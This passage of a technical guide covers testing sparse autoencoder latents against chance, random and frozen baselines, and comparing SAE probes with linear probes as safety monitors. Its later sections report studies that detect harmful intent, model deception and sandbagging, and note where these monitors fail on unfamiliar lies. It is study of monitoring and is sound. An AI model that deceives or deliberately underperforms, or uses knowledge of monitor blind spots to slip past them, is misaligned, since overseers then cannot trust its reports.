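To see what luck alone would give, replace the latents with 16,384 scores that are unrelated to the labels, never tie, and are independent of one another. Take one such score first. With m positive and n negative prompts there are mn pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the positive prompt scores higher. Each pair is a fair coin toss, with a variance of 1/4. But pairs that share a prompt are correlated. One prompt beats two others with probability 1/3, since each of the three is equally likely to come top, so the covariance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Each pair shares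 its positive prompt with n − 1 other pairs and its negative prompt with m − 1. The variance of the number of wins is therefore

mn/4 + mn(n − 1)/12 + mn(m − 1)/12 = mn(m + n + 1)/12

Dividing by (mn)² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the AUROC:

√((m + n + 1) / 12mn) = √(101 / 30,000) ≈ 0.058

With 50 prompts on each side, the AUROC of one meaningless score follows a normal curve closely, so it exceeds 0.6 only about 4% of the time. The best of many does far better. If Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, then all N of them fall below z with probability Φ(z)ᴺ, and the average of the largest is

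E[max] = ∫ z d(Φ(z)ᴺ) ≈ 3.97 for N = 16,384

The best meaningless score is about four standard deviations above guessing, at 0.5 + 3.97 × 0.058 ≈ 0.73, so the student's best latent did only as well as the best meaningless one would by luck. The normal curve slightly overstates values this extreme, but correcting for that lowers the answer by less than 0.01.

A wider dictionary raises the best meaningless score only slowly, to about 0.76 for 262,144 latents. Adding prompts lowers it much faster, and with 200 in each set, the best of 16,384 meaningless scores would reach only about 0.61.

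Real latents violate two of the formula's assumptions. They are zero on many prompts, which produces ties, and related latents tend to fire together. A latent that fires on five of the 50 dose questions and nothing else has an AUROC of only 0.55, because ties count as half a win. To reach 0.73 with no false alarms, it would have to fire on 23 of the 50. Ties and correlations therefore usually make the chance maximum lower than 0.73, but the student can't calculate how much lower from the formula.

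Shuffling the labels shows how high the best AUROC among all the latents can get by chance. The student stores the strength of every latent on every prompt in a table of 100 rows and 16,384 columns. They then reassign the labels "dose question" and "other" at random, recompute the AUROC of every latent, and record the highest. They do this 999 times. If 12 of the shuffled maxima are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The table stays the same, so each shuffle preserves every tie and correlation among the latents.

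The shuffles have to follow the design of the prompts. If each dose question has a matched partner, the student should swap labels only within pairs, and if ten prompts come from one template, those ten should move together. Each shuffle also has to repeat every choice the student made by looking at the results, such as trying four layers and keeping the best one. Testing on held-back prompts is another way to correct for this selection. Because the latent is chosen beforehand, its AUROC under chance goes back to 0.5, give or take 0.058.

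### Freezing part of the dictionary

Testing a feature on new prompts rules out matches that were only coincidences in the original prompts. But a random direction may happen to line up with a concept, and it would then keep detecting that concept in new text. Finding out whether a trained SAE does better requires building a partly random SAE and running the same tests on it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. Each activation had 100 entries and was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 random directions. They gave their SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data, then measured how close the nearest latent came to each true direction.

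When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE types (JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's result to its fixed number of active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. In a second version, a few features were common and most were rare, as seems to be the case in language models. All four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

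This result is a concern for Gemma Scope, since both suites use JumpReLU and the second adds Matryoshka training. It shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. It is harder to infer how often real SAEs fail in this way. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so the artificial features interfered with each other much more than random directions would in the real model. Training settings also affect the results. On SynthSAEBench, a more elaborate artificial benchmark with correlated and nested features, the same three types reached average best similarities of only 0.31 to 0.50. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used that benchmark's recommended settings and a somewhat different measure, and found average similarities of 0.56 to 0.79 for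 most of 35 trained SAEs. Switching to TopK does not solve the problem, because its advantage disappeared when Korznikov and colleagues moved to a real model.

For that part they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with three frozen designs:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. The encoder learns as usual.
- The *frozen encoder* does the reverse. The scores that decide when a latent fires stay random, and only the thresholds and the directions learn.
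- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets the directions learn, but each has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They used four tests. Explained variance measures reconstruction. Interpretation is scored in the usual automated way, by how accurately a language model predicts which of 100 sequences activate a latent. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on the one or few latents that best separate two classes of text, and guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, they replaced some latents on "Paris" in a sentence such as "Paris is in France" with their values on "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language, and the score averages these two parts.

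The paper's headline is that the baselines match trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures come from different designs. The full results for the BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160 show no design that keeps up everywhere:

| Design | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
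|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The strictly frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but does badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but does worse at probing. Both strict designs reconstruct far less than the trained SAE, including with JumpReLU, where they explain about 0.6 of the variance and the trained SAE explains 0.85.

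### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

The soft-frozen design gives the closest matches on interpretation and editing, and it is much less random than its name suggests. A direction d with a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 to its random start r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6v

where v is any direction at right angles to r, and training is free to choose it. Among 73,728 random starts in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature has a similarity of about 0.09 with it. A latent that begins there and turns towards the feature as far as the rule allows ends up at 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.996 ≈ 0.67. Leask and colleagues treated about 0.4 as a close match between two Gemma Scope SAEs.

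Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the random starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the soft-frozen SAE can't be finding true features. The calculation rules out a near-perfect match, but a latent could still point mostly towards the feature and partly in a random direction. The researchers chose this threshold because ordinary SAEs still had similarities of about 0.8 to their starting directions a tenth of the way through training, when reconstruction had almost levelled off. On that evidence, a soft-frozen SAE is more like an ordinary SAE stopped early in training than a random one.

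A second problem concerns what the tests measure. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder, so each latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. Another version had entirely random weights and a threshold set to give the same L0.

| Test | Gemma Scope SAE | Shuffled decoder | Fully random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
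| Interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made no difference to probing or interpretation, because those tests depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both frozen-decoder designs still train the encoder, so in two of the three headline comparisons the baseline had learned the part being tested. The frozen encoder is the fairer control for these two, and it did clearly worse. It scored 0.638 against 0.721 for probing, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretation. Editing does depend on the decoder directions, and the strictly frozen decoder lowered that score from 0.720 to 0.554. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail the first half of the task and fully succeed at the second.

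This weakens the claim that random SAEs match trained ones, but the evidence still supports the conclusion of Korznikov and colleagues, which they describe as a criticism of the tests and not a verdict on SAEs. When they tightened the soft-frozen rule from 0.8 to 0.95, which by the calculation above caps the similarity with a given feature at about 0.4, the causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and one-latent probing fell from 0.659 to 0.637. A fully random SAE reaches 0.744 on Chanin's probing test, about two thirds of the way from guessing to the Gemma Scope score. An encoder that has to work with fixed random directions still learns firing patterns that a language model can describe. A high interpretation score therefore doesn't prove that a latent's direction means something, because the score doesn't depend on the direction.

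The comparison may also make random directions look better than they would in a typical Gemma Scope study. The lowest L0 Korznikov and colleagues tried was 80, while the makers of Gemma Scope 2 suggest 30 to 60, and more active latents give random directions more ways to combine. Korznikov and colleagues haven't tested transcoders or crosscoders and don't claim the same gaps would appear there.

### Randomising the language model

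An SAE could learn all the structure in a model's activations and still reveal nothing about the model's training, if that structure was already in the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by randomising the model but not the SAE.

They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. A third used Pythia's published weights from before training. They also ran a control in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. For each version they trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens, drew 100 latents from each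 SAE, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe the latents and then judge which tokens in new passages activated them.

The randomised models' interpretation scores were close to the trained models' scores and much further from the control's. Reconstruction measures followed the same pattern. Repeating some runs with a billion tokens didn't change this pattern, nor did varying the width and sparsity of the SAEs on the 160-million-parameter model.

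The latents themselves were different, however. In a randomised Pythia 6.9B, one latent at layer 20 fires on "Stark", whether in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company or in Tony Stark. Another, at layer 12, fires on the word "small". In the trained model, one at layer 8 fires on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development. To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues took the share qₜ of a latent's total activation that falls on each token t, and computed the entropy

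H = −Σₜ qₜ log₂ qₜ

which is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight. In the trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it tended to stay low. When they plotted entropy against interpretation score for Pythia 6.9B, only the trained model had latents that were high on both, meaning that they fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

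A random model can score so well because a latent for one word is very easy to describe. In the later layers of the trained 6.9B model, the scores seemed to get worse, perhaps because the latents there stood for something more complicated. A higher average score may therefore just mean that the latents are simpler.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons for sparse structure in a model that has learned nothing. One is that the input already has it and random layers pass it on. If an activation is x = Dz plus noise, where z is a sparse list of features and D holds their directions, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

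Wx = (WD)z + W(noise)

which has the same sparse list with new directions. The other is that random layers add such structure themselves. In small experiments a random two-layer network did make its inputs look sparser, and the group leaves open which of the two matters more. The control suggests that consistent token vectors are essential in either case.

The paper's claims have become narrower since January 2025, when its title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the first version, Heap and colleagues suggested that SAEs give limited insight into the computations a model has learned. In the revised version, presented at ICLR 2026, they say that SAEs may well capture more in trained models than in random ones, but they object to treating a high average score as proof of this. The entropy results support the narrower claim. Korznikov and colleagues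 cite the work as evidence that SAEs find spurious features, which is a stronger claim than the revised paper makes. "Spurious" is also a strange word for a latent that reliably detects "Stark". The latent is real, but it reflects the text and the tokenizer, so it is not enough to show what Gemma learned.

### Which of these gaps are larger than the noise?

Benchmark scores move even when nobody changes the SAE. In May 2026 Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests and the source of most of those used above. He ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, and worked out how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

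smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Here s is the standard deviation over the five runs, √2 allows for noise in both scores, and 2.78 is the critical value for a standard deviation estimated from so few runs. The table compares the gaps between trained SAEs and the best frozen design on each test with these thresholds.

| Test | Trained | Best frozen | Gap | Smallest reliable difference |
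|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | −0.008 | 0.004 |

The trained SAEs score higher on interpretation and five-latent probing, lower on editing, and about the same on one-latent probing. The interpretation gap of 0.03 may be noise, though, because Korznikov and colleagues average their score over only 200 latents, while Chanin averages over 1,000. If the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of latents, the threshold rises from 0.016 for 1,000 latents to about 0.016 × √5 ≈ 0.036 for 200, which is larger than the gap.

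The thresholds also account only for variation between repeated tests of the same SAE. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their experiments with three seeds, and their editing scores had standard deviations of 0.049 for the trained SAEs and 0.038 for the soft-frozen ones, compared with 0.001 for Chanin's scores. The soft-frozen SAEs' lead of 0.008 is therefore far too small to show that they are better at editing. The gap of 0.029 in one-latent probing has a standard error of about 0.017, so it could easily be due to chance. The five-latent gap is about three standard errors, and the strictly frozen decoder's loss of 0.166 on editing is about five, so both are probably real.

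Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests support this reading. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs reconstructed significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence of equality. The probing gap was also wider at layer 19, where the trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.813 and the best frozen one scored 0.736.

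The editing test is almost useless outside layer 12. At the Llama layer, the trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.527 on it, and one frozen version scored 0.485 despite explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing. Since an SAE that failed completely can score almost as well as a trained one, a tie on this test is not evidence about the quality of either SAE.

Heap and colleagues averaged scores over 100 latents per SAE. By the same square-root rule, they would have struggled to detect differences much below 0.05, though their version of the score differs from Chanin's and the rule is only approximate.

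A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also checked the scores against artificial data with known features. Sparse probing did fairly well. For features the SAE had room to learn, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones, depending on the task and the number of latents. This is evidence against dismissing the probing results as noise. Two other SAEBench tests, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, did so badly that Chanin advises against using them. Scores on both could fall as an SAE trained for longer, and a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on Spurious Correlation Removal.

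Even the better tests are coarse. When Chanin compared four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, with three training runs of each, only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from the effects of the seed and of when training stopped. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. The tests can still detect large differences. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new dictionary-learning method that beat Gemma Scope's SAEs on both sparse probing and causal editing at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 524,000 latents, it matched them on probing after about 6 million training tokens, compared with the 8 billion used for the Gemma Scope SAEs. The new method may be very efficient, but reaching this level of probing performance may also take little learning, as the frozen baselines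 suggest.

### What a user of released SAEs can afford

Shuffling labels takes almost no extra compute, because it reuses activations the student has already stored. Testing a fully random SAE takes only slightly more. The student draws random encoder and decoder weights of the same shape as the released SAE's and sets one threshold for all latents so that the L0 matches. Chanin used 20,000 tokens to set this threshold. The student then repeats the whole search for a drug-dose latent. If the released SAE's best latent has an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out prompts and the best random one has 0.90, the student should report both. Running SAEBench's probing or editing tests on a random SAE takes 20 to 40 minutes on one H100, a high-end data-centre GPU.

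Frozen baselines require training. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on a single A100. Training three frozen designs and a fully trained SAE for comparison would therefore take 48 hours for one seed and 144 for three. The student can't use the released SAE as the fully trained one, because it saw 16 times as much text and any gap would mix the effects of freezing and more data. The mismatch could even hide a real difference, since Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often get higher interpretation scores. Training every SAE on 8 billion tokens would take around 190 A100-hours each at the same rate. Chanin's smaller SAEs, with 33,000 latents, trained on 1.5 billion tokens in about 12 hours on an H100, a newer GPU, but even at that rate 8 billion tokens would take more than 60 hours per SAE.

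Randomising Gemma's weights takes a few lines of code, but the released SAE won't work on the randomised model. Its encoder and thresholds were fitted to the trained model's activations, and the randomised model represents the same information along different directions. If the SAE's latents fired on nonsense there, the student would learn only that the SAE didn't fit that model. A fair comparison requires training two new SAEs with the same data and settings, one for the randomised model and one for the trained model. Training both would take about 24 A100-hours with 500 million tokens at Korznikov and colleagues' rate, or about 5 with the 100 million tokens that Heap and colleagues used. The result would apply to the Gemma Scope SAE only to the extent that the new SAE for the trained model resembles it.

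Most students won't need to go that far for a claim about one latent. They can compute the entropy of the latent's activation over tokens from the examples they have already collected. If the entropy is low, they should look again at the near misses. If the latent fires on "mg" as strongly in the soup sentences as in a dose question, it is the kind that Heap and colleagues also found in untrained models.

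## Comparing safety-behaviour detectors with linear probes

Suppose the student's next latent fires on requests for help with causing harm and on little else. The student may want to use it as a detector, but a simpler method might work better. The obvious alternative is a linear probe, which needs the same labelled prompts but no SAE. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how such probes went from diagnostic tools to safety monitors. They need little extra compute because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway.

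### The two kinds of probe

A linear probe gives each number in an activation x a weight and adds up the weighted numbers to get a score:

s(x) = w·x + b

The logistic function p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability. Training starts from N labelled activations, with yᵢ = 1 for harmful prompts and yᵢ = −1 for harmless ones, and looks for the weights that minimise

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢs(xᵢ))) + λ‖w‖²

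The first term is large when the probe gives a harmful prompt a low score or a harmless prompt a high score. The second term keeps the weights small. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe has 3,584 weights.

A k-sparse SAE probe has only k. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank the latents by the size of the difference Dⱼ from the section on finding latents, ignoring its sign. They keep the top k and train the same kind of classifier on their strengths:

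s(x) = b + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ, where j runs over the k chosen latents

With k = 1, the probe is just a single latent with a cut-off.

Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to do better than linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. If most harmful prompts in the training data are short, a probe that gives some weight to length will do well on more prompts from the same source but fail on long harmful ones. More data from that source won't correct this, because the pattern is real there. A linear probe can give small weights to hundreds of such clues. If latents represent the model's main concepts, a probe limited to five latents should have to use them on concepts like violence and danger.

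### DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment

Smith and colleagues tested this at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The label was whether the user meant harm, regardless of whether the model refused. They used 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts of the same kind, and 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts from other datasets. They disguised some harmful requests with known jailbreaks and placed some harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, so that the wording alone would mislead. The out-of-distribution prompts used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks from those in the training prompts.

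The linear probe was almost perfect on all three sets. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x, and measured how much AUROC this cost:

| | Training | Validation | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the linear probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with the original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with an SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

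A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 misranks about one pair in 1,000. Lowering the AUROC by 0.048 raises that to about one in 20.

The best single latent could not fit the training set. With five to twenty latents, the sparse probes were nearly perfect on training and validation prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on the out-of-distribution set. The team had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real conversations closed about half the gap, and training them from scratch on conversations did no better.

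Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it. The category may also be fuzzy, since it depends on what the people labelling the prompts consider harmful, but then it is odd that a linear probe generalises so well. Perhaps the model has the relevant concepts and the SAE learned them badly or missed some. Misleading clues may also have latents just as clean as those for the real signal, in which case sparsity would not help a probe pick the right ones.

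The reconstruction result is some evidence that the dictionary had missed something. Because x̂ = c + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, a linear probe on the reconstruction computes

w·x̂ = w·c + Σⱼ zⱼ(w·dⱼ)

and can therefore draw on every active latent at once. Its loss can't come from having too few latents. Some of what a probe needs on unfamiliar prompts must have been in the leftover error x − x̂, or at least have been harder to find without it.

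Two things complicate the comparison. The team had used SAE latents to clean formatting differences out of its data, which probably helped the linear probe too. The linear probe also scored 0.999, so the experiment could show that SAEs were worse or tied, but not that they were better.

### More than a hundred other tasks

Harmful intent might have been a bad task for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one statement follows from another, and ran them on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope. They tried five methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents.

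They asked whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the other five methods. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation AUROC and measured it on test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. This avoids training dozens of SAE probes and reporting whichever does best on the test set. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation AUROC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Only those 14 tasks could change the average, so the SAE probes chosen there did worse on average than the methods they replaced.

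They then made the tasks harder, since a good set of concepts should help most when the data is poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, or let one class make up as little as 5% of it. SAE probes had the best validation score on up to 40 tasks, but on average they brought no meaningful improvement. They also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. This made validation scores unreliable, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again the SAE did not help. In eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, such as text in another language, SAE probes often generalised worse.

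In one of these failures, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. The cause became clear when the team translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on English and did not activate on French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it depended on language. In two of the tasks, using a language model to remove latents whose labels seemed irrelevant raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the change of distribution had lowered it.

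The study may be a little unfair to SAEs. The team used layer 20 throughout because the raw-activation methods did best there. A probe with thousands of weights can combine weak signals to detect a concept at a layer that doesn't represent it cleanly, while a probe with 16 latents may not be able to. The team also grants that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

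Newer SAEs have not changed the picture much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE types on Gemma 2 2B and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) trained a new type that beat both earlier SAEs and raw activations on SAEBench's probing tasks, but they call its gains on the 113 tasks marginal. They also write that improved SAEs have addressed the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues, but marginal gains are weak evidence for that claim.

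### Pooling over tokens

The best-known result favouring SAEs comes from Anthropic's *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), in which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. The SAEs' training data included extra biology text, and the SAE classifiers used each latent's maximum activation across a prompt's tokens. On artificial test prompts, they matched or slightly outperformed classifiers trained on raw activations. On one set of prompts in other languages and encodings, they scored 0.96 against 0.90. The raw-activation classifiers did better on prompts written by people. Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

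Taking the maximum over tokens suits latents, since a latent that fires anywhere in a long prompt may be informative. It suits raw activations badly. Each raw number mixes many concepts, so the largest value it reaches has no particular meaning. Bricken and colleagues' pooled baseline did exactly this, and Kantamneni and colleagues replied with a stronger one, an attention-pooled probe:

s = Σₜ aₜ(v·xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q·xᵤ)

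Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector q determines how much each token counts, and v is an ordinary linear probe. Training can therefore put nearly all the weight on the few tokens that matter.

When both sides used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. Pooled SAE probes against last-token baselines won on 19.6%, which looks like a breakthrough. Adding attention-pooled probes to the baselines brought the figure down to 8.7%. The team ran the pooled methods on 60 tasks, so the final drop amounts to six or seven tasks at most. But most of the apparent advantage of SAEs had come from pooling, which raw activations can use too. The project's earlier results had looked better for SAEs. Its 2024 write-up had the title *SAE Probing: What Is It Good For? Absolutely Something!*

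OpenAI's results are somewhat more favourable to SAEs. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used GPT-4o and an SAE with 512,000 latents. Given enough training data, pooled SAE probes beat last-token probes at detecting harassment, violence and false answers, but they did worse on unfamiliar data in two of four tests. Tillman and Mossing didn't try attention pooling. They also found that adding a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to the prompt and probing the last token needed fewer labelled examples and generalised better, though it took more computation.

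*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that the positive and negative results need not conflict, because the studies differ in their features, classifiers, baselines and pooling. That seems right, and it means that a finding that SAE probes beat linear probes is usable only if we know which linear probes were tested.

### Answerability and deception

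In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for signs in the chat version of Gemma 2 of whether a question can be answered from the information given. This property is more abstract than a topic, and it looks different in a news article than in a set of equations. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents. On questions about short passages, the best single latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and linear probes about 0.9. Neither was reliable on other kinds of question. The linear probe did badly on whether the model could know a celebrity's age, although a few latents did well. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions.

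Combining latents improved accuracy on the original dataset but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Heindrich and colleagues also found latents that worked well on those other datasets, but the search on the original data had not picked them. They see this as a sign that SAEs have potential. That potential is hard to use, because finding those latents required labels from the new setting, and anyone with such labels could also train a new linear probe.

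Deception is the property that safety researchers would most like to detect. Smith and colleagues mention work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at it. In July 2026, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, reported a closer contest on Gemma 2 27B. They ran the same probes on raw activations and on all 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 31. The training data consisted of 1,000 examples from one dataset, and the test sets contained other kinds of lie. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression:

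| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The scores in the two columns are close mostly because both detectors failed. With a score of 0.35, the probe does worse than guessing, because it tends to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues did no significance tests, so small differences between the columns are weak evidence that one detector is better.

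The information was present. Moustafa and colleagues also asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive and probed the activations at that point. Probes trained on the original data scored 0.43 to 0.58. Probes whose training data included examples of the same kind of lie scored 0.61 to 0.92 on the same tokens. The training data affected the scores far more than the choice between activations and latents.

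Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe trained on role-played deception scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. New probes trained on each test's own data scored 0.87 to 0.95. Yoo and Skapars then split the role-play activations into 100 principal components (the directions along which they vary most), had a language model describe each one, and kept the 19 whose descriptions sounded most general. This raised the score on the second insider-trading test from 0.706 to 0.881, but the sandbagging score only from 0.606 to 0.662. Picking directions by their meaning, which was supposed to be the advantage of SAEs, therefore worked to some extent with a much older method that takes much less compute.

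### A result with Gemma Scope 2

The newest comparison concerns topics, which are easier to detect than deception. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built monitors that label each token of a Gemma 3 response, as it is generated, with one of seven business topics, such as legal or healthcare. The monitors are small neural networks that can also use earlier tokens. One version reads 150 Gemma Scope 2 latents at each of the last ten layers, and the other reads the raw activations of those layers. The scores below are F1 percentages for the 4B model, averaged over topics. Sizes for the latent version include the 3.84 million encoder weights needed to compute its 1,500 latents.

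| Network | F1, SAE | F1, raw | Weights, SAE | Weights, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.4 | 96.3 | 5.9 million | 20.7 million |
| Convolutional | 95.5 | 97.5 | 7.4 million | 9.7 million |
| Transformer | 95.0 | 94.9 | 5.2 million | 7.6 million |

Mallagundla and Patel conclude that the SAE isn't necessary for accuracy but keeps the monitor small and lets people inspect its inputs. Inspection is a real advantage if the labels are right. The SAE's size advantage is less certain, because most of the reduction comes from feeding the network 1,500 numbers instead of 25,600. Mallagundla and Patel didn't try compressing the raw activations to 1,500 numbers another way, such as with principal components.

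They also cite a more favourable case from the company Goodfire, which reported that SAE probes trained on artificial examples found personal data in real traffic at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, and transferred better than other probes. Yet Goodfire's own guide to SAEs, from September 2026, advises against using one when the target concept is known in advance, which is the case for most safety detectors.

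### How to make the comparison fair

A student who wants to claim that an SAE detector is better than a linear probe, or as good, could proceed as follows.

1. Split the prompts into training, validation and test sets before looking at any latent. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), near-duplicates go into the same set, and so do all the altered versions of a prompt. Otherwise a detector can score well on the test by recognising prompts it has nearly seen.
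2. Give both methods the same activations. If the SAE probe may choose among four layers, so may the linear probe, and if one pools over tokens, the other needs attention pooling or something equally suitable.
3. Match the tuning. Three SAEs with four values of k are twelve attempts, so the linear probe should get twelve settings too. Make every choice on validation data.
4. Add baselines that use only the text, such as a word-count classifier and a language model that answers yes or no. If counting words works as well as either probe, the result says little about Gemma's activations.
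5. Hold back at least one whole kind of example, such as one type of lie, and don't use it for any choice, including the choice of latents.
6. Report the difference between the methods with an error bar, and the false alarms at a fixed threshold.

To get an error bar, the student can draw test prompts at random with replacement, keeping related prompts together, and recompute the difference in AUROC on each draw. The middle 95% of the differences from a thousand draws gives an interval. Both methods have to use the same draws, since a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Kantamneni and colleagues' changed-distribution tests had 300 prompts each. At that size, with half the prompts positive, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.018 by a standard approximation, so a lead of 0.01 on one such test would be very weak evidence that one method is better. The student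 should also repeat the training with several random splits, because the benchmark noise described earlier shows that results from a single run can be misleading.

False alarms matter because a threshold often doesn't carry over to new data. On lies about identity, Moustafa and colleagues' logistic probe on raw activations caught 93% of lies at the default threshold, but its AUROC was only 0.67. Together, these figures imply that the probe also flagged at least about 28% of honest answers. If f is the share of honest answers flagged, the AUROC must be at least 0.93 × (1 − f), because the probe catches at least 93% of lies at every looser threshold, so f is at least 1 − 0.67/0.93. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* sets its threshold on harmless validation prompts, aiming for at most 5% false alarms. A 5% rate is reasonable on a balanced test but far too high when harmful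 prompts are rare.

### A good linear probe doesn't show use either

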